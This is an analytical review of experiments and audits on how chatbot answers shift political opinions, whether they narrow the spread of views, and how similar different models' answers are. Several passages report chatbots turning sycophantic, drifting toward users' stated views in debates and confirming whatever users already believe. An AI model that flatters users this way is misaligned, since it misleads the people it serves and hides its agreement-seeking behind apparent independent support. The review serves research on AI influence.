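Very few experiments test what a model does when nobody asks it to take a side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's summaries or ones by GPT-4o. The model wrote one version after being told to act as a historian and teacher, and two others with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

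| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summary moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. This is the most direct evidence that an ordinary answer can shift opinion, but it is fragile. When Shu and colleagues split readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summary had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. The deliberately liberal version moved all three groups by similar amounts. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, so it probably widened the gap between the groups slightly.

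Participants read each text once and answered immediately, and the study didn't test them again later. Both events were left-wing protests, although GPT-4o's default summaries of a wider set of similar events also leaned liberal. Wikipedia also has its own framing, so the experiment measures the difference between two sources and can't show which of them left readers closer to a fair view.

Chatbots may move opinions no more than ordinary searching does. In the British trials reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 1,147 people researched two of four political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Their opinions on the topics they researched became somewhat more progressive relative to their opinions on the other two, and the change was almost identical in both groups.

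A follow-up with 1,711 people found that instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic did not increase its effect on beliefs. The apparent conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues may partly reflect the study's design. The persuasive model argued for a randomly chosen side, while the main analysis compared belief in true and false statements, so effects in opposite directions may have canceled out. Participants also had a research task, which may have kept the conversation on facts.

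### Turning the shifts into weights

Dividing each shift by the distance between people's starting point and the chatbot's position gives a rough weight. The distances below are plausible assumptions for the people in each experiment, so only large differences between the weights mean much.

| People and task | Shift | Assumed distance | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults, political issues | 9.4 of 100 | 50 | 0.19 |
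| British adults who disagreed at the start | 15.2 of 100 | 75 | 0.20 |
| Likely Trump voters, pro-Harris chatbot | 3.9 of 100 | 90 | 0.04 |
| Canadian and Polish opposition voters | About 10 of 100 | 90 | 0.11 |
| Conspiracy believers | About 10 of 100 | 75 | 0.13 |
| Essay writers with a slanted assistant | Nearly 0.5 on a five-point scale | 2 | Just under 0.25 |

The town's residents gave a weight of 0.2 to an answer about the congestion charge. That is reasonable for an issue on which many people have no firm opinion, but several times too high for opinions about a well-known presidential candidate.

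The historical summaries don't fit into the table because the two groups read different texts. In the averaging model, the difference between the groups' opinions is the weight times the difference between the texts' positions. A shift of 0.1 implies a weight of 0.2 if GPT-4o's account was half a point more liberal than Wikipedia's, and 0.1 if it was a full point more liberal. So a small shift doesn't show that people ignored the answer. They may have given it as much weight as people in the other experiments gave a chatbot that was arguing with them, and moved less because the two texts were not far apart.

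Experiments that instruct a chatbot to persuade overstate how much ordinary answers move opinions, mainly because the chatbot leaves out most of what favors the other side. People may also give its answers more weight than usual because they contain so many claims. The conversations were long, and the participants were paid. AISI doubts that many people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy political discussions outside a survey. Rand, a senior researcher on both the British and the election studies, makes a similar point in Waldron's article.

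The experiments may understate some effects, however. Participants in the election studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, but someone who asks an ordinary question gets no such warning. People also use chatbots repeatedly, and AlphaGalileo's press release on the historical summaries, *AI's hidden bias*, suggests that modest effects could compound.

If people give an answer a weight of 0.2, they move 20% of the way toward its position. If two-fifths of that shift lasts, each answer closes 8% of the remaining distance. By this rough calculation, ten answers with the same position would move a person 57% of the way toward it. The true figure is probably much lower, because few people ask about the same issue ten times and the tenth answer contains little they haven't already read. Repeated answers also can't move people past the position those answers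 take. If ordinary answers lean only slightly, many years of them would produce only a slight lean in the average opinion. The larger effect would be a narrower spread of opinion, as people on both sides moved toward the same point.

### When accurate information changes minds

Some of these shifts are improvements. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after seeing the evidence against it now agrees with more people, so the spread of beliefs has fallen. But that person has also become broader by considering new evidence, and it would be odd to call this narrowing just because beliefs converged.

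The pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots both made mostly accurate claims but moved people in opposite directions, so at most one of them moved people in the direction that a full account of the facts would support. Rand told Waldron that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Argyle similarly argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that opinions in a democracy can follow the better argument only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

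A more demanding test is whether the shift would last after people heard the other side's accurate facts. Debunking does fairly well on this test. When researchers told models to use only accurate information, the models lost most of their ability to promote conspiracy theories, which suggests that few accurate facts support those theories. For candidates and policies, each side has plenty of accurate facts to cite. A voter who talks only to the Harris chatbot learns many true things but may still end up with a more one-sided picture than before. To find out, researchers would have to let the same person talk to both chatbots and measure how much of the first shift remained.

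The historical summaries are harder to classify. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, found that people who read AI summaries remembered more facts than people who read Wikipedia articles or experts' blog posts. A reader can therefore come away from GPT-4o's account both better informed and slightly more liberal. The lean comes from emphasis, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Either text broadens the knowledge of someone who had never heard of the Seattle strike. If there is an objection to the AI version, it is that many other people may be getting the same emphasis.

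Facts also settle only part of most political questions. An answer about the congestion charge can accurately report how much traffic would fall and what a nurse on night shifts would pay. If residents' estimates of those numbers converge, they have learned something. But how much the nurse's costs should count against cleaner air is a question of values, and the answer's accuracy can't explain why residents who read it would come to agree on that too.

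## Do people who use the same chatbots come to think alike?

Most experiments on persuasion report only the average shift in opinion. Fewer studies directly measure the differences between people. Some compare the spread of opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and others compare how similar people's writing and ideas are with and without a chatbot.

### Political opinions after an ordinary conversation

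*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) surveyed 4,088 Americans before and after a conversation with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The survey covered 65 policy proposals, 29 of them on taxes, benefits, climate and voting, and 36 on how chatbots should behave. Each person rated the proposals in one topic from 0 to 10.

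The researchers chose these proposals because earlier deliberative polls had used them. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. Then they repeat the survey. Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four American polls from 2019 to 2023 as a standard for how good discussion changes opinions.

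The conversations were closer to ordinary use than those in most persuasion experiments. Three-quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic, while the control group discussed travel. Those in the first group could start with a ready-made message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner and stated no opinion. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the only instruction these chatbots received was to keep their model name and company secret. Participants sent an average of 6.6 messages in about ten minutes.

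Afterward, a typical rating had moved by 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots. About 44% of people said that the conversation had changed their views. The average shifts resembled those in the polls, so proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain it through chatbot conversations. The travel group showed no such pattern. But the conversations and the polls had opposite effects on how spread out people's ratings were.

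| Change on the 0-to-10 scale | Chatbot conversations | Deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, political proposals | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Standard deviation, proposals about chatbots | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The rise in spread was larger than chance would explain, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from answering the same questions twice. This is weak evidence that chatbots drive opinions apart, though better evidence that they did not bring them together. A p-value of 0.07 puts the estimated difference between the groups almost two standard errors from zero. If spread rose more in the discussion group than in the travel group, as the results suggest, the plausible range for the difference runs from almost zero to about twice the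 estimate, which leaves very little room for convergence.

Under the averaging model, by contrast, a shared answer should bring people's views closer together. If the standard deviation was 3 points at the start, which is a guess, and everyone had moved a tenth of the way toward the same position, it would have fallen by 0.3 points.

Hewitt and colleagues also found no reliable difference in how the six models changed people's views, although participants rated some models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. If this is right, using different chatbots does not keep people's opinions varied. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

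### How an average can shift without convergence

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the contrast with the polls, since a chatbot may contradict people less than a fellow citizen with different politics would. They did not test this, and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives a reason to doubt it. The chatbots in that experiment also mostly supported what users were already inclined to do, yet the two sides moved closer together. However, most of the decisions were not political, and Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between two sides, which can shrink even when the total spread does not.

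The partisan figures show where the extra spread came from. For two equally large parties,

total variance = average variance within each party + (gap between the parties ÷ 2)²

If the standard deviation rises from 3 to 3.1, the total variance rises by 0.61, of which a partisan gap widening from 2 to 2.03 accounts for only 0.03. On these assumed starting values, almost all of the increase came from Democrats and Republicans differing more from members of their own party. Spread rose about as much on the proposals about chatbots, where few people can have had a party line to defend, as on the political ones.

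*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations, helps explain how this can happen. A chatbot without persuasive instructions still shifted opinions, and it moved people further if they had disagreed with it at the start. In the control group, each additional point of initial opinion went with 1.02 additional points at the end. Among people who talked to this chatbot, the figure was about 0.90. That slope alone would bring people closer together, but individual reactions also vary around it:

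Var(new) = slope² × Var(old) + Var(individual reactions)

With a slope of 0.9, a standard deviation of 3 would fall to 2.7, but individual reactions with a standard deviation of 1.3 would bring it back up to 3. The changes in *DeliberationBench* were about this large, since an average change of 0.94 to 1.30 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.6. Some of this variation is careless answering. The rest reflects differences that the averaging model leaves out: what each person asked, which arguments they found convincing, and what the chatbot happened to raise.

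The strength of people's initial views may matter too. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. Judging from the transcripts, people with moderate views were easier to convince, while some with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. If moderates move away from the middle and people with extreme views stay where they are, opinions become more spread out, even though nobody has become hostile to the other side.

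### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

Convergence should be easiest to find on factual questions, because people who learn the right answer end up agreeing. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran trials on such questions for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Their survey of 2,499 British adults after the 2024 general election found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. The institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes the fear behind the research, which is that a single fluent answer could leave voters with narrower or unreliable perspectives.

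In the main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false claims before and after using a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Looking up a topic raised belief in true claims and lowered belief in false ones, with an estimated effect of 0.26 compared with topics they did not look up. The effect differed between chatbots and search by only 0.02, though the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so a difference of up to half the effect remains possible. Chatbot users also finished sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search users.

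The researchers also found no difference in "extremism", which they defined unusually, as switching from one side of the rating scale to the other. A whole group could move from mild to total agreement without affecting this measure. The paper also divides the 1-to-7 scale at 3.5 instead of its midpoint, 4, so a person who moves from slight disagreement to neutrality counts as having switched.

The follow-up trial, in which a sycophantic GPT-4o changed beliefs about as much as the ordinary version, has a similar limitation. A sycophantic chatbot would confirm correct beliefs for some people and mistaken ones for others. These effects could cancel out in the average even as the two groups' beliefs moved further apart. The trials show that chatbots informed people about as well as search did, but without the standard deviations, we can't tell which of the two made people's beliefs more alike.

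In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who could follow a chatbot in a small network moved toward the correct answer. After the researchers removed the chatbot, the people these participants went on to follow had more accurate beliefs than the people the control group followed. Shared information can therefore lead people toward the same belief indirectly, through the people they follow, and in this case the belief was correct.

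### When the chatbot moves toward the user

A person and a chatbot can also come to agree because the chatbot changes its position. For *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans to debate one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. GPT-4o always started on the side opposite the participant's. One group debated a standard chatbot, and another debated one that had been given their background and opinions. A control group read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web.

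The researchers measured opinions on a nine-point scale and then compressed the ratings to five points. After the debate, they asked the model for its own rating based on the conversation.

| Group | Average change in the person's rating | Average change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The debates did not change people's opinions significantly more than the fixed statement did. The model's position moved much further than people's did. With the standard chatbot, the distance between person and model fell from 3.5 points to 1.7. If we assume the two started at equal distances from the middle of the scale, the person started at about 4.7 and the model at about 1.3. By the end, the model was at about 2.5, still on its original side of the scale but close to neutral.

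In 89 of the 166 debates, or 54%, the gap narrowed mainly because the model moved. In 36 debates, or 22%, it narrowed mainly because the person did. The paper gives higher percentages for the model, 62% and 64%, because it leaves out debates in which the gap did not narrow. (The three groups add up to 249 people, although the paper gives 259 as the number analyzed.)

Jiang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that moves toward its user's views could reduce the diversity of viewpoints that user meets. Across the population, however, this shift leaves views more spread out. Two people who disagree about GPS trackers would each end up with a chatbot closer to their own view, so the chatbots would no longer pull them toward the same position. In the averaging model, this is a rise in the covariance between answers and beliefs. People also underestimated how far the chatbot had moved, so they may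 mistake its growing agreement for independent support.

The starting point was artificial, since an ordinary chatbot does not begin by opposing its user. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and OpenAI has since changed how its models handle disagreement. The experiment still suggests that first replies may overstate how similar the answers people get are, because two users can get the same opening answer and quite different ones ten messages later.

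### Chatbots designed to reduce disagreement

Chatbots can bring people's views closer together when researchers design them to do so. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials, with 811 and 838 Americans, in which a chatbot reduced polarization, and the effects were still present a month later. Researchers instructed the chatbot to move people toward the middle of the scale, using arguments suited to where they started. It did about as well as paid human persuaders and a fixed text, so the effects don't seem to have depended on conversation or AI.

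Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 1,035 people talk to chatbots that argued against their most polarized views. The conversations reduced polarization on the issues they discussed.

In these experiments, people converged because they got different answers. A chatbot that argues against each user's view can make people more alike than one that gives everyone the same answer. In the town voting on a congestion charge, opponents start at 2.5 and supporters at 7.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Giving everyone an answer at 5 reduces the standard deviation to 2.0. If opponents instead get an answer at 7.5 and supporters get one at 2.5, the standard deviation falls to 1.5.

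People may also become more or less certain of a position without changing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could make people hold their political attitudes less strongly, but not more strongly. A person who becomes less certain may give the same rating as before but be easier for the next source to persuade, so measuring only positions could miss an early stage of convergence.

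### More similar writing and ideas

Evidence of convergence is much stronger for what people write than for what they think. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser reported that when writers got story ideas from a language model, readers judged their stories more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that people wrote more similar essays when they used a model trained on human feedback.

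Later experiments on brainstorming found the same trade-off. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people without it, but different people's ideas were closer in meaning. Less experienced or less creative writers benefited most. Each person could therefore have more ideas while the group had less variety. A good shared answer could do the same for beliefs, increasing the breadth of what each person believes while reducing the spread between people.

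Chatbots can also make people from different countries write more alike. The 2025 preprint of the same review describes an experiment in which Indian participants wrote about subjects such as food with help from a model. Their essays became more like those of American participants, with fewer references to local rituals and symbols.

These studies measure several kinds of similarity. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing as ways in which essays can become more alike. Two essays with the same phrasing may defend opposite conclusions, so claims and examples are more relevant to belief than style is. Researchers often measure similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, which may not separate similar claims from similar style.

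### Whether similar text means similar belief

Some of the review's own evidence shows that texts can become more alike without their authors' beliefs changing. When researchers had language models polish Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays, the texts became more uniform in complexity, and it became harder to predict an author's political affiliation, personality or age from them. Rewriting a text does not change its author's age or politics, so the polishing removed signs of differences that still existed.

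Padmakumar and He's experiment points to the same conclusion. They traced the greater similarity mainly to the text the model contributed, while the text people typed themselves stayed about as varied as before.

Sourati and colleagues argue that the influence does extend to thought. Their most direct evidence about opinions is the earlier co-writing experiment, in which a slanted assistant changed people's survey answers as well as their essays. The experiment shows that writing with a model can affect belief, but because the experimenters chose which side the assistant favored, it does not show that people who write with an ordinary assistant come to hold more similar views.

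In their review, Sourati and colleagues also suggest that chatbots could make people think more alike by affecting what they remember. When people recall an event together, they tend to remember the details that the group mentions and forget the ones it leaves out. Sourati and colleagues expect the same effect on a much larger scale when a chatbot gives millions of people the same details. This is plausible and fits the finding that people who read a featured snippet often adopt its kind of reason. If it is correct, the reasons people give should converge before their positions do. A town could remain evenly split over the congestion charge while almost everyone on both sides talks about journey times.

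Uniform writing can also affect people who never use a chatbot. Someone who reads twenty similar essays encounters fewer arguments than someone who reads twenty different ones, whatever the writers privately believe. According to the review, though, too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder, so some standardization can be useful. More uniform writing is a reason to expect less variety in what people read, but it is only indirect evidence about how much their beliefs vary.

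### Longer records of chatbot use

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, but habits of thought could take months to change. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such change in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a site offering free access to ChatGPT models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related the concepts were. Their main measure runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated.

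Over the year, the diversity of concepts connected with morality, politics or religion fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend also turned downward after each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Qiu and colleagues take this as early evidence that people and models reinforce each other's ideas. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed toward less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

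Concepts are also an imperfect measure of beliefs. People who argue for and against a wealth tax use many of the same concepts. If GPT-4 users gradually asked about fewer subjects, the diversity of concepts would fall even if no one changed their mind. Different people may also have used the site at different times.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, report that liberal and conservative users of Reddit's largest political forum moved further apart after ChatGPT's release. They analyzed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on which phrases Democrats and Republicans use in Congress. They then compared the three months before and after the release on November 30, 2022 with the same months a year earlier.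 By this comparison, liberal users became more liberal by 0.003 and conservative users more conservative by about the same amount.

The way the researchers sorted people may have produced these shifts without any real change in views. They classified people as liberal or conservative by their comments between June and the start of December 2021, a period that includes the first three months of the comparison year. Someone who happened to use several liberal phrases that autumn would count as liberal, and would probably seem more moderate afterward even if their views stayed the same. The coefficients in the paper show this pattern.

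| Period | Liberal authors' shift toward the center | Conservative authors' shift toward the center |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Starting point | Starting point |
| Winter 2021–22 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| Autumn 2022, before ChatGPT | 0.0043 | 0.0020 |
| Winter 2022–23, after ChatGPT | 0.0042 | 0.0023 |

Both groups moved toward the center as soon as the classification period ended. They hardly moved after ChatGPT's release, and the method counts the lack of a second move as polarization. The researchers also tested false release dates three weeks, six months and one year earlier, and found no polarization. But the date one year earlier falls at the end of the classification period, when both groups were moving toward the center, so the method would be expected to find no polarization there whether or not ChatGPT had an effect. The study also found that comments flagged as AI-written tended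 to echo the post they replied to, which does not depend on this comparison. That finding is evidence of agreement in text, but the forum records do not show who used ChatGPT or what they believed.

Randomized experiments over longer periods have so far measured learning. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, with either ChatGPT or Google, and to keep a diary. The Google group added a term to each search to remove the AI summary. On average, the ChatGPT group did worse on a final knowledge test, especially on questions that required them to apply or evaluate what they had learned. Their diaries suggest that the conversational format narrowed what they asked about and led them to explore less.

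This is a reason to worry about breadth, and it contrasts with the equal gains in the British trials. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Checking a few political claims takes one session and suits a direct answer, while planning meals requires people to work out principles for themselves. Shallower learning can also affect the people someone later advises. infoDOCKET (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 people rated advice without knowing where it came from. They rated advice from chatbot users as less helpful and informative than advice from people who had searched the web, and they were less willing to follow it.

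None of these longer studies randomly assigned some people to use a chatbot and tracked how much the same people's opinions varied over time. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal, would track political attitudes during six months of unrestricted chatbot use. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), chatbot companies privately hold a large share of the data from everyday use. Qiu and colleagues think these companies are best placed to run randomized tests, but they suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users. Agarwal and Sen used a similar extension to hide Google's summaries.

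## Audits of whether different people get the same answer

AI answers can bring people's beliefs closer together only if people who ask about the same thing get roughly the same answer, or at least answers that don't lean toward what they already believe. To check this, auditors ask several systems the same questions, or ask one system the same questions while posing as different users.

### Sources and tone

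The systems that Huang and colleagues tested drew on quite different websites, although the study's overlap percentages make the difference look larger than it is. The researchers listed each system's 100 most cited domains, then divided the number of domains on both lists by the number on at least one. The OpenAI model with search and Google's AI Overviews overlapped by 24% on this measure, which means they shared about 39 of their top 100 domains. AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results overlapped by 68%, or about 81 shared domains. So people who read Google's summary instead of its links still depend on mostly the same websites, but people who switch to the OpenAI model do not. That model took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for both Google systems.

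Huang and colleagues' word counts support their conclusion that searching removes tentative language from answers, but not their conclusion that it preserves confident language. Words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, making up 1.0% of the text when the OpenAI model answered from memory, 0.7% when it searched, and 0.5% in AI Overviews. Tentative words fell only somewhat more steeply, so the balance shifted slightly toward certainty. The two systems that searched were about equally cautious on history, education and business, where AI Overviews appeared most often, and differed most on technology and travel.

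To see how closely answers followed their sources, the researchers split each answer into single factual claims and had a language model estimate whether each cited page supported them. The average probability of support was 0.50 for the OpenAI model and 0.45 for AI Overviews, even though AI Overviews cited nearly twice as many pages. AI Overviews also drew less on pages with a negative tone, by 14 percentage points. An apparent preference for long documents came largely from the method, since it nearly vanished when the researchers averaged over all of a page's passages instead of taking the best match.

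Different sources can still lead to the same conclusion, and Huang and colleagues did not compare conclusions. They also did not measure political slant or personalization, and their queries were mostly requests for facts that people had typed into Google around 2018. A study they cite, by Hu and colleagues, did compare answers. It found that two kinds of single answer from Google, AI Overviews and featured snippets, conflicted with each other on 33% of queries about baby care and pregnancy.

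*The News with ChatGPT* compared 592,008 articles that GPT-4o News and Google News retrieved for more than 80,000 political queries in eleven countries. GPT-4o's articles were less relevant and more controversial, but slightly less partisan. In an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India, those who used GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognizing misinformation. People who switch from Google News to a chatbot would therefore read different articles, though partisanship is not the main difference.

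### Similar text from different models

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers used text-comparison software to score how similar pairs of answers were, from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts the software treats as identical.

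Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For 79% of requests, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Two Alibaba models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

For comparison, the researchers reported that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those pairs answered different requests, so they had no topic in common. A revised version of the paper calls this comparison only a reference for the scale. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original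 study.

Among the pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% had similarity scores above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of pairs did, even with a text-generation method meant to increase variety. The models therefore repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request in the same kind of prose.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the original paper's main example, in which metaphors for time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. When they had a language model label the original data, 90% of the answers compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. In a way, these answers are even more alike than the original paper suggested. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the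 submissions were AI-written.

As with the essays in the writing experiments, similar texts can support opposite conclusions. To find out whether different systems would move people toward the same position, researchers have to classify the position each text supports.

### Similar positions on political issues

*IssueBench*, by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), did this for 212 issues that people had raised in real conversations with chatbots. They combined each issue with 1,000 real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", and tested eight models from four developers in November 2024. One of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, then rated each response on a five-point scale from entirely favorable to entirely unfavorable, or marked it as a refusal.

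On 180 of the 212 issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts took the same position, which was for or against on 111 issues and neutral or mixed on 69. Some of this consistency is harmless, since 25 of the issues were crimes or hateful ideologies such as racism. But the models also regularly wrote in favor of gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided.

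The models also agreed closely with one another. Röttger and colleagues compared how often the models in each pair took each position, on a scale from 0 for identical behavior to 1 for completely different behavior. Averaged over all issues, the least similar pair scored 0.02. Because the scale compresses small gaps, two models would score about 0.02 on an issue if one wrote favorably half the time and the other two-thirds of the time. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, on which Alibaba's Qwen was more favorable or neutral than models from the United States.

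The researchers could compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, using responses to an online poll. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 issues, and more extreme than the average voter of either party on 10. The poll respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent their parties well.

Stanford's business school describes a test by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Choosing a different chatbot would therefore do less to keep opinions varied than the differences in sources suggest.

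### How short answers become one-sided

A 2026 test by the *Washington Post* seems to show much larger differences between models. The newspaper asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

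| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gemini presented both sides almost every time, while GPT-5.5 usually presented only one. Arya leaned left, although Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises it as conservative. Only Grok often gave purely right-leaning answers. Brookings had also found that chatbots changed little as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one clear exception.

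However, the *Post* had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested how much these instructions affected the results. Under the newspaper's instructions, GPT-5.5 again gave left-only answers about 80% of the time. Without the word limit, the share was 62%, and without any of the instructions it was 34%. The author then removed questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, for which the *Post* had assigned one party a position that few people in that party hold. On the remaining questions, 16% of GPT-5.5's answers were left-only. The same steps reduced Claude Opus 4.8's share of left-only answers from 38% to zero.

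An answer can present both sides and still favor one. In the replication, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions showed at least a slight preference for the left, compared with 30% of Claude's. AI models did the scoring, although one of them matched the *Post*'s own labels on 178 of 180 answers. So the tested models do differ, but less than the *Post*'s figures suggest, and mostly in how far their answers lean in the same direction.

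The word limit is unrealistic for a chatbot, but some single answers are short. The AI Overviews that Huang and colleagues collected averaged 83 words, and a voice assistant may read out only a sentence or two. The replication suggests that when a model answers briefly, it may leave out the second side's arguments and so give a person less breadth than it would in a long answer.

### The case for moderation

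John Burn-Murdoch argued in the *Financial Times* in March 2026 that if most chatbots take similar positions near the center, they could pull people away from the extremes. According to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, he used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and found that the main chatbots tend to nudge users toward the political center, while social media amplifies fringe views. He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the center-left and Grok on the center-right.

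James Rosen-Birch describes Burn-Murdoch's method in a critical article in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, used the survey to tell half of them what to believe, and had them discuss politics with each chatbot. He then calculated each simulated user's new opinion as a weighted average of their first opinion (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%).

This is the averaging model with w = 0.2. The analysis therefore measures the chatbots' positions but assumes that people move toward them. If a chatbot takes the same position with everyone, the formula makes the spread of opinion fall by exactly a fifth, whatever that position is. A simulated user who starts on the same side of the center as the chatbot, but further out, always ends up more moderate.

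Rosen-Birch calls the 20% weight arbitrary. It is close to the weight implied by the British persuasion experiment that Burn-Murdoch cited, but the chatbots in that experiment were trying to persuade people. The formula also ignores that people react differently to the same answer. In *DeliberationBench*, where real people had ordinary conversations with chatbots, opinions did not become less spread out.

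Rosen-Birch's other main objection is that chatbots tend to agree with their users. If they do, a conservative and a progressive will not get the same moderate reply, and the convergence will be smaller than a fifth, by an amount that depends on how closely the answers follow the user.

### When the user states a position or a party

The simplest way to change an answer is to ask for a particular side. When Röttger and colleagues replaced a neutral issue such as "capitalism" with "capitalism being good", GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently favorable texts on 167 of the 212 issues. When they described the issue as bad, it wrote consistently unfavorable texts on 197. Many of these texts briefly mentioned the other side. So two people with opposite views can get opposite essays from the same model, even though its answers to neutral requests hardly vary.

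Most people word their questions less bluntly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that the company's models stayed close to objective when prompts were neutral or slightly slanted, and showed moderate bias when prompts were emotionally charged. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show political bias, but that is a share of all responses, including those that have nothing to do with politics.

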